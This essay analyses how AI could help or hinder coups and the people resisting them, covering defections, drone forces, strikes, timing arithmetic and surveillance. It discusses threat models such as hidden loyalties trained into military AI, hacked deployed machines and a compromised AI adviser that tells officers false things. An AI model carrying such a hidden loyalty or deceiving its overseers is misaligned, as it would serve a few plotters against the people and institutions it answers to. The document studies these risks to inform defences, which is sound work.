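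That figure compares success with outright failure. If campaigns without defections won as often as they failed, campaigns with defections would win 46 times for every failure, a success rate of about 98 percent instead of 50. The model estimates the effects of nine factors from only 94 campaigns, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Stephan and Chenoweth also say they can't establish cause, because their data don't show what happened first. Soldiers may desert a government because they expect it to fall, in which case the defections are partly a result of the campaign's success.

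Contrary to what the researchers expected, nonviolent methods did not significantly raise the chance that security forces would defect. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without such defections. In many of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, for example, officials and other civilians abandoned the government but the security forces did not. But a leader who doubts that his soldiers will shoot may never order them to, so the possibility of refusal can protect a crowd even when no soldier refuses.

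Governments were getting better at preventing defection before AI had much to do with it. Waging Nonviolence lists this among Chenoweth's possible reasons for the falling success rate of protest movements, and Peace Science Digest mentions that rulers pay off their inner circle. Opponents can respond by making defection easier. In May 2021 members of Myanmar's armed forces founded a network called People's Embrace, which offers defectors housing and safe passage, and money when it has the funds.

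### The argument for an army without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, April 2025) that AI could make this kind of refusal irrelevant if machines can do a soldier's work. They expect armies to buy such drones and robots, cautiously at first, because rival armies will be doing the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly predicts that military leaders will come to prefer AI because it is faster than human operators and may be cheaper. People seizing power wouldn't need a whole army of machines. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

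The machines would also have to obey one person. A head of state often commands the armed forces already, so he can ask for machines that follow his orders and call it the normal chain of command. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcaster Daniel Filan that programming military robots this way might be completely legal under current law. Forethought also describes more covert routes. An AI company's chief executive could train a hidden loyalty into the systems, or a group with the best hacking tools could take over machines the army had already deployed.

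A ruler with obedient machines would still need the country to function. Tom Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers who had seized power handed it back after many parts of society stopped cooperating. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse, and then strikes would lose their effect too.

If all of this held, a crowd that gathered in one hour instead of six would gain nothing, because the extra time helps only while somebody with power is undecided. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion. A government that depends on human forces can't treat its soldiers, or the people they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. AI would weaken both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, adds that a group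 outside the state might build its own automated force.

These arguments are about future systems, not observed ones. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms experts and robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers, which it says are far beyond what existed in 2025. It notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### What armed machines can do in 2026

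Some weapons already attack without a person's help. According to Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Peace Index, Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can identify 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack after losing radio or GPS signals. Russia has munitions that identify targets without an operator. These weapons are also cheap enough to mass-produce. Ukraine produced nearly five million drones in 2025.

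A drone that can recognize a tank and blow it up can't do most of what people seizing power need on the first night. To drag lawmakers out of parliament, as Yoon wanted, a machine would have to get through a barricade, tell a lawmaker from a journalist and carry someone who is struggling without killing her. Afterwards, somebody has to search, guard and feed the prisoners. There seems to be no documented case of machines doing this work on their own.

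Consolidators who only want to empty a square need much less. In 2018, Israeli forces used human-piloted drones to drop tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border. Explosive drones could clear a crowd more brutally. Iran's government showed in January 2026 that mass killing can clear the streets, although people did the shooting. But a massacre in the first hours might turn undecided commanders against the consolidators.

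Drones also need people on the ground. A small battery-powered drone can fly for roughly half an hour, so keeping 100 of them over a capital day and night takes 4,800 flights a day, each with a fresh battery. If changing a battery takes two minutes, that is 160 hours of work a day, or 20 people working eight-hour shifts. Others have to repair the drones and plan their flights, though automatic charging stations would reduce the number of workers. A drone patrol therefore needs dozens of people, where foot patrols would need hundreds or thousands.

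Desk work is easier to automate. Vision of Humanity reports that US Central Command used software to cut a process from hours or days to seconds, and carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Software could likewise do much of the paperwork of a ministry or a police headquarters. But replacing officials also means taking over their passwords, their legal authority and their knowledge of how things get done. Soldiers can't do that overnight, though a sitting leader might over several years.

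Even partial automation can make it harder for a crowd to succeed. Suppose consolidators have 2,000 soldiers and need 1,000 of them to hold the capital, so they fail if more than half refuse. If machines do the work of 600 soldiers, the consolidators need only 400 people, and more than 80 percent have to refuse. The crowd's task is probably even harder than this, because the consolidators would pick the 400 soldiers they trust most. If machines do the work of all 1,000, refusal alone can't stop the coup, though soldiers who turn their weapons on the consolidators still might.

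### Who could still refuse

Automation gives each remaining person more power to obstruct. Little changes if one of 1,000 soldiers goes home, but a drone fleet may soon stop flying if it loses the only engineer who can update its software. But a few dozen specialists are easier to choose for their loyalty, pay well and watch than 1,000 soldiers.

Protesters would find it harder to reach drone operators. They can talk to a soldier at a gate, but a drone operator may be in a locked room on the other side of the city. He sees the crowd on a screen, and nobody in it can see him or ask him to stop. Still, some people refuse without a crowd in front of them. The officer who delayed the helicopters over Seoul did it from a control room.

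A crowd could also help officers judge whether they are getting false information. Forethought imagines an army whose officers all rely on the same AI adviser. A hacker could make it tell every officer at once that the rest of the army supports the coup. Singh says plotters use radio broadcasts for the same purpose. An officer who can see 50,000 protesters from his window has a reason to doubt the adviser, and the sooner they gather, the fewer orders he will have carried out because he believed it.

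Companies that supply the systems could withdraw them. NewsDay's *When AI says, ‘no’ to war*, an opinion column in a Zimbabwean newspaper, warns that African states relying on foreign technology could face security risks if providers refuse service. The same dependence might help people resisting a coup. But there seems to be no documented case of a supplier switching off a system during a coup, and SpaceX's decision to disable its terminals in Uganda shows that companies may side with whoever controls the regulator. Suppliers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model that runs on the army's own computers.

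*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that strong states depend on virtues such as loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which algorithms can only simulate, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Someone consolidating power may not care whether a drone feels loyal as long as it fires, but a drone with no loyalty can be used by anyone who has its access codes. A rival general or a foreign intelligence service with those codes could turn the force against its owner. A presidential guard would be harder to take over this way.

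Foreign governments would remain outside the consolidators' control. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession in Dili, the capital of East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. A British film-maker recorded the massacre, and the independence movement then concentrated on winning over Indonesians and foreign governments. Nearly eight years later, under heavy international pressure and after a change of president in Indonesia, the East Timorese voted for independence. They did not need the occupying army to change sides. But that took far longer than a consolidation period. Stephan and Chenoweth also found that, across all their cases, sanctions made no difference to whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded.

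### What strikes could still stop

Chenoweth argues that strikes put more pressure on a government than marches do. Strikes can also win over powerful people. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions, according to *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*.

AI could undo more of this in some jobs than in others. A language model could keep a tax office answering letters while its clerks stayed at home, provided someone had already connected it to the records. It can't replace striking nurses, railway workers or the crews who repair power lines. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China against the coronavirus, and the government closed all but three checkpoints. A strike by power workers could also disable some of the consolidators'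 machines, because data centres and drone batteries need electricity.

Robots may eventually do these jobs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots would still have to learn the work, and at $18 an hour they would cost far more than most workers earn in the countries where coups are most common. Rulers could instead threaten strikers, as they long have, and armed drones would make this easier. But people working under threat can deliberately work slowly or make mistakes.

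Even if AI replaced the workers, companies would still need customers, so people could boycott them. However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that labour's share of income might shrink a great deal, leaving most income to the owners of capital and land. Boycotts by ordinary people would then hurt companies much less. Governments might also come to depend more on taxes from AI companies than from citizens, which Forethought expects would give them less reason to care what citizens want.

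Strikes are usually too slow to decide the first night of a coup. If AI weakened strikes, the people seizing power would benefit most in the following weeks, when a new government that can't run the trains or pay its staff starts to look likely to fall.

### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

Soldiers and officials have often protected constitutions by disobeying orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* asks whether military AI systems can allow for such disobedience. Forethought thinks developers should train AI systems to follow the law, which would include refusing to take part in a coup. It also recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage one, and that some orders require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

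The night of 3 December 2024 shows how hard it would be to train machines to follow the law in a crisis. When Yoon sent soldiers to the Assembly, he was the lawful president, and the constitution allows presidents to declare martial law in certain emergencies. The courts later found that he had violated the constitution, but the first ruling took four months. A robot that had to judge at 23:00 whether the declaration was lawful might well have obeyed. A narrow rule, such as never keeping legislators out of parliament, would have been much easier to apply. After the vote at 01:02 the law was clearer, but a robot would have needed a trustworthy way to learn the result, such as a message digitally signed by the speaker and his deputies.

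People consolidating power would try to mislead the machines. Forethought points out that AI systems usually know less than people do about what is happening, and that someone could give them false reports. A leader with a powerful AI adviser could also search for a legal argument that the machines accept, even if human soldiers would dismiss it. And armies may resist buying weapons that can refuse orders, because an enemy might find a way to make them refuse in a war.

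It may not be enough for machines to refuse to help with a coup. Tom Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed with 10 percent of the machines loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Developers may find it safest to build machines that stop when they are unsure, but this would help whoever moved first. To prevent the coup, the 90 percent would have to act against the 10 percent, and few people would want weapons that decide on their own when to start fighting.

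Copies of the same system also tend to make the same choice. If 20 officers get an unlawful order and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1 percent. If 20 drones run the same model, which also has a 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 80 percent. If the drones are split among three independently developed models, it is still 51 percent. This is one reason for Forethought's advice to use several suppliers. On the other hand, if the shared model refuses, the consolidators lose every drone at once, which is worse for them than most mutinies.

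Such rules could be a real obstacle if AI companies, parliaments and armies agree on them early, but a weak one against a leader who can rewrite them before he acts. Forethought argues that other powerful people would resist the removal of some of these rules, and that a government can't change the terms of a supplier's contract on its own. A leader could still switch suppliers.

### Human, mixed and fully automated forces

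What opponents can achieve depends on how much human consent the consolidators' forces still need.

| | People do the work | People and machines share it | Machines need nobody's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | Can make soldiers stall or change sides | Can reach soldiers in the street, but few operators | Can show other countries what is happening, at great risk |
| Strikes | Can stop services and cut revenue | Can also stop repairs and power for the machines | Work only where the economy still needs people |
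| Courts | Can give soldiers a lawful reason to refuse, and try them later | Can also order suppliers and operators to stop | Work only if the machines obey rulings |
| Legislatures | Can vote to end an emergency, as in Seoul | Can also limit what the army automates | Must act before the army buys the machines |

Every coup described so far, including those in South Korea and Myanmar, belongs in the first column. Some armies are now moving into the second, mostly in wars against other armies. In mixed forces, time still helps a crowd, because the consolidators need some people, who may be undecided. But the crowd has to win over more of the soldiers, or somehow reach the operators.

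An army could reach the third column long before the economy does, because destroying things is easier to automate than nursing or fixing a water main. A ruler might then have an army that protesters can't persuade to hold its fire, and still depend on millions of people going to work. Joining a crowd would then be very dangerous, and strikes by people who stay at home might be the better form of resistance. Organizers would need unions and strike funds more than a way to gather crowds quickly.

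If machines do both kinds of work, people can't do much once the seizure of power has begun. Refusal would then have to come in the years before, while soldiers can still refuse to do their jobs and a parliament can still reject a contract for weapons controlled by one person. But it has been hard to get large crowds to protest procurement rules.

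## Whose speed gain is larger, and when?

AI probably speeds up consolidators more than their opponents. Finding people mostly means searching records, which software does well, while opponents spend most of the first night travelling and gathering. But the side that gains more speed doesn't necessarily finish first.

### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of a job *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. If the steps follow one another, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If writing the code for a change takes a fifth of the time, a tool that writes it 20 times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.24 times as fast, and even an instant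 tool would raise that only to 1.25.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to people working with AI agents. The people still have to say what they want, check the results and correct mistakes, and a job twice as large takes about twice as much of this work. Much of the work in a seizure of power is also physical, and Liang notes that physical steps, which the model leaves out, would add further delay.

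In an invented example, opponents need 150 minutes to get enough legislators into parliament and hold a vote, about as long as it took in Seoul. They spend 40 of those minutes on information tasks, such as checking the news, translating an appeal and working out which roads are open. If AI makes these tasks ten times as fast, they take 4 minutes and the total falls to 114 minutes, so the opponents are about 1.3 times as fast overall.

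The consolidators need 7 days to identify and locate the people who could organize a longer resistance, and 3 days to arrest them. The same tenfold gain cuts the 7 days to 0.7 and the total from 10 days to 3.7, so the consolidators become 2.7 times as fast.

Better AI widens this gap. If it made the information tasks a hundred times as fast instead of ten, opponents would save less than four more minutes, while consolidators would save another 15 hours. With an older model that made those tasks only five times as fast, opponents would take just four minutes longer than with the tenfold one. On the first night, having any usable model therefore matters much more to opponents than having the best one.

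### The faster side can still lose

The consolidators gain about twice as much speed in this example, but they still lose. Parliament votes after 114 minutes, when most of the arrests are still days away, and if the soldiers then go home, nobody will make those arrests.

The consolidators' other job on the first night is to take control of parliament. Suppose this takes them 140 minutes, including 20 for planning and sorting reports. Without AI, they finish ten minutes before the opponents. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at planning and sorting reports, the consolidators need 122 minutes and the opponents 114, so the opponents finish eight minutes earlier.

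A longer contest can turn out the other way. Suppose the soldiers hold parliament and opponents need six days, including one spent on information tasks, to bring out a crowd large enough to make commanders hesitate. The table shows how these hypothetical contests end under different assumptions.

| | Opponents need | Consolidators need | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First night** | | | |
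| Neither side has AI | 150 minutes | 140 minutes | Consolidators |
| Both have AI | 114 minutes | 122 minutes | Opponents |
| Only consolidators have AI | 150 minutes | 122 minutes | Consolidators |
| Both have AI, but opponents need 15 minutes to check its work | 129 minutes | 122 minutes | Consolidators |
| **Following days** | | | |
| Neither side has AI | 6 days | 10 days | Opponents |
| Both have AI | 5.1 days | 3.7 days | Consolidators |
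| Both have AI, but consolidators need 2 days to check its matches | 5.1 days | 5.7 days | Opponents |
| Both have AI, and consolidators identified everyone beforehand | 5.1 days | 3 days | Consolidators |

AI helps the opponents win the first race and the consolidators win the second, but time spent checking the AI's work can reverse either result. Delhi's police were still verifying facial recognition matches weeks after the protests, so two days may be optimistic.

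Consolidators who have identified everyone in advance need three days whether or not they have AI. Their speed-up during the coup is therefore 1, the lowest in the table, yet they finish sooner than in any other case. Opponents who had prepared all their information tasks would need 110 minutes without AI, less than the 114 they need with AI but no preparation. Preparation saves either side more time than a tenfold gain from AI, but only the consolidators know the date. Opponents also can't work out in advance which roads the soldiers will block.

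The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before. When steps overlap, as *Between Spark and Silicon* points out, the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. In Seoul, lawmakers set off while others were still spreading the news, so faster writing would have saved them very little time. Consolidators can overlap their steps too, by sending teams after the first names while analysts look for the rest. They would then need about seven days without AI and three with it.

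The arithmetic also leaves out how each side can slow the other. A crowd can block the arrest teams' route, and a single arrest can remove the person who would have called the crowd. The consolidators may get most of the benefit of their arrest list from the first ten arrests.

Consolidators may be able to shorten even the three days of arrests. During a bank scandal in China's Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red, which kept them from travelling to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses the case to argue that such controls breed anger, and protests against covid restrictions did break out in several cities that November. But the officials stopped the depositors without arresting them, and the wider protests came months later. Consolidators could do the same only where people already need such a code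 to get around.

### What tips the balance

The examples above vary how quickly each side works, but several other conditions decide whether a side can use that speed at all.

| Condition | Favours opponents | Favours consolidators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Open | Cut, while officials keep access | Lawmakers in Seoul organized by phone. In Myanmar, Fertig found about 25 percent fewer protest events after the army cut mobile data |
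| Security forces | People, who can stall or refuse | Machines that obey one person | Yoon's soldiers took their time. There is no coup by machines to compare |
| Arrest lists | Missing or out of date | Ready, with addresses | Yoon's men couldn't find their 14 targets. Myanmar's army detained its main targets before dawn |
| A trusted caller | Free and able to reach a broadcaster | Detained or cut off | Yeltsin and Erdoğan were free. Aung San Suu Kyi was in custody when her letter appeared |
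| Organizations | Unions and parties that can call on members | Crowds with no structure behind them | Sudan's unions kept protests going through a long social media block |
| Strong AI models | Both sides have them | Only the state has them | Chenoweth and colleagues warn of shutdowns and of licences that movements can't afford. There is no known coup that this decided |

The evidence on networks is the strongest. The evidence on the trusted caller comes from a few famous cases, and leaders may stay free because the plotters are disorganized, which would also make the coup easier to defeat.

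These conditions also affect each other. A shutdown does less damage if a union has already told its members where to gather, and an arrest list does more damage if only one person can credibly call a protest. Chenoweth argues that every autocrat relies on the cooperation of many groups, and that movements win by drawing in people from across society, including some from those groups. A movement that broad would also be harder for consolidators to stop by arresting a few people.

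AI could help opponents prepare for several of these conditions at once. Chenoweth and colleagues suggest that a specially trained model could read a movement's plans and propose how the government might respond, so that organizers can find weak points in advance. They also say that governments may already be using similar tools against movements. A plan tested this way could still fail if the consolidators do something the model didn't propose.

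### Three views of who gains more

CANVAS thinks people consolidating power gain more from AI than the movements resisting them, and Chenoweth warned in 2025 that movements' slow adoption of AI might be widening the gap. An online Journal of Democracy article reports that Egypt's government uses AI to scan keywords and hashtags to predict protests and stop them early.

80,000 Hours makes a stronger claim about future systems, expecting the people with the best AI to gain the most. Like Forethought, it also thinks strikes would lose their force. Rulers who don't need other people's cooperation would also save the time it takes to win it.

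In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) reach a more surprising result with a mathematical model. In the simplest version, the opposition chooses how much effort *p* to put into organizing, and the government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventing this. The government falls with probability *p*(1 − *r*). Each side's cost is its effort squared, divided by 2*t*, where *t* is the level of technology, so better technology makes both organizing and repression easier.

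The opposition does best by choosing *p* = *t*(1 − *r*), and the government by choosing *r* = *tp*. Solving the two equations gives *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²) and *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²), so the government falls with probability *t*/(1 + *t*²)². When *t* rises from 0.5 to 2, the opposition's effort stays at 0.4, but the government's rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the probability that the government falls drops from 32 to 8 percent.

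Technology therefore helps the opposition up to a point (here *t* ≈ 0.58) and hurts it afterwards. Dragu and Lupu also consider a technology that makes only organizing easier. The government still represses more because it expects more opposition, and past a certain level of technology its chance of falling also declines in this case. But such a technology always leaves the government worse off, so the government would prefer to block it.

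Nobody can measure *t*, so we can't tell from the model which side of the peak AI is on. The model is also about prevention, and Dragu and Lupu say that a government facing large protests has already failed at that. Their result therefore applies much better to the years a sitting leader spends weakening his opponents before a self-coup than to the night of the coup.

Anastasopoulos and Lian come closest to arguing that opponents gain enough. They grant that AI is good at finding people the authorities already suspect, but think it is bad at picking unknown opponents out of a whole population. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Working around the clock at three hours per person, 50 arrest teams would take 25 days to get through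 them all.

That could give opponents time, since many of the people who start a protest, like the musician in Seoul, have never been on a list. But the people seizing power may need only the well-known names on the first night. Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that surveillance frightens people partly because they believe it sees everything, and that the fear fades once they see it fail. That belief can keep people at home immediately, but they may need months to discover the failures.

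Iran shows the limits of this argument. Cameras didn't stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, but the government survived by shooting protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that governments have far more resources, and that turning the weaknesses of AI into gains for democracy remains a major challenge.

Chenoweth and colleagues are closest to the view that the outcome depends on access and preparation. They warn against generalizing from movements in the United States, since access to AI, the need for it and trust in it all vary between countries. A movement that organizes mostly offline may lose little by going without AI.

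Equal access to AI would not produce equal gains, however. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, distinguish between unequal access to AI and unequal advantage from the same AI, as when a government combines it with an existing security apparatus. In the invented race, both sides had a tenfold tool, but the consolidators gained more because it could do more of their work.

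The three views partly concern different periods. Dragu and Lupu study the time before anyone mobilizes, and Anastasopoulos and Lian mostly discuss governments and citizens adapting to each other over months or years. Nobody seems to have measured how much time AI saves each side in the first hours of a real coup.

Researchers also disagree about who learns to use a new technology first. Dragu and Lupu write that activists often see its uses before government bureaucracies do, while Anastasopoulos and Lian think the state often leads at first. Both can be right, because anyone can start using a messaging app in minutes, but connecting a city's cameras takes money and years.

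### If everyone has a strong model

Spreading strong models widely would help opponents who can't get access to them now. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, so that nobody gets too far ahead. But plotters would get them too. Big undertakings have always required persuading many people to take part, and AI could do much of their work. A group with a model good at hacking might also disable a phone network without sending soldiers to the operators' offices.

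Fewer plotters means fewer people who might talk. In another invented example, a plot needs 40 people, each with a 2 percent chance of giving it away, so it has about a 45 percent chance of staying secret. If AI cuts the number of people to 15, that chance rises to about 74 percent.

Suppose there are 100 such plots. Without AI, about 45 lead to a coup attempt, and if opponents defeat half of these, about 22 succeed. With AI, about 74 lead to an attempt. If AI also helps opponents defeat 60 percent of attempts instead of 50, about 30 still succeed. Opponents would have to defeat about 70 percent to keep the number of successful coups at 22.

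The example assumes that AI replaces all the plotters at the same rate and that the number of plots does not change. If coups became easier to prepare, more people might attempt them. But for now, even plotters who use AI need enough soldiers to take the key sites, and they need the rest of the army not to stop them.

The danger also depends on who is plotting. A president planning a self-coup already has staff, police files and government contracts with AI companies, so he gains little when the public gets the same models. His opponents may gain a lot. Junior officers or a group outside the state would gain more from public access than the president would. 80,000 Hours warns that a measure against one kind of power grab can make another easier. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies might stop a company from seizing power but help officials who want to do so.

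For models too dangerous to release, 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. In a self-coup, though, the legislature is one of the president's first targets. If its access depended on a government contract, the president could cancel the contract immediately, so legislators would need an agreement that the executive couldn't end.

People resisting a seizure of power could call others to parliament without the most dangerous AI capabilities. An older open-weight model on the legislature's own computers would be enough. Spreading such models would give plotters some help with planning, but much less than they would get from a model that could break into a phone company.
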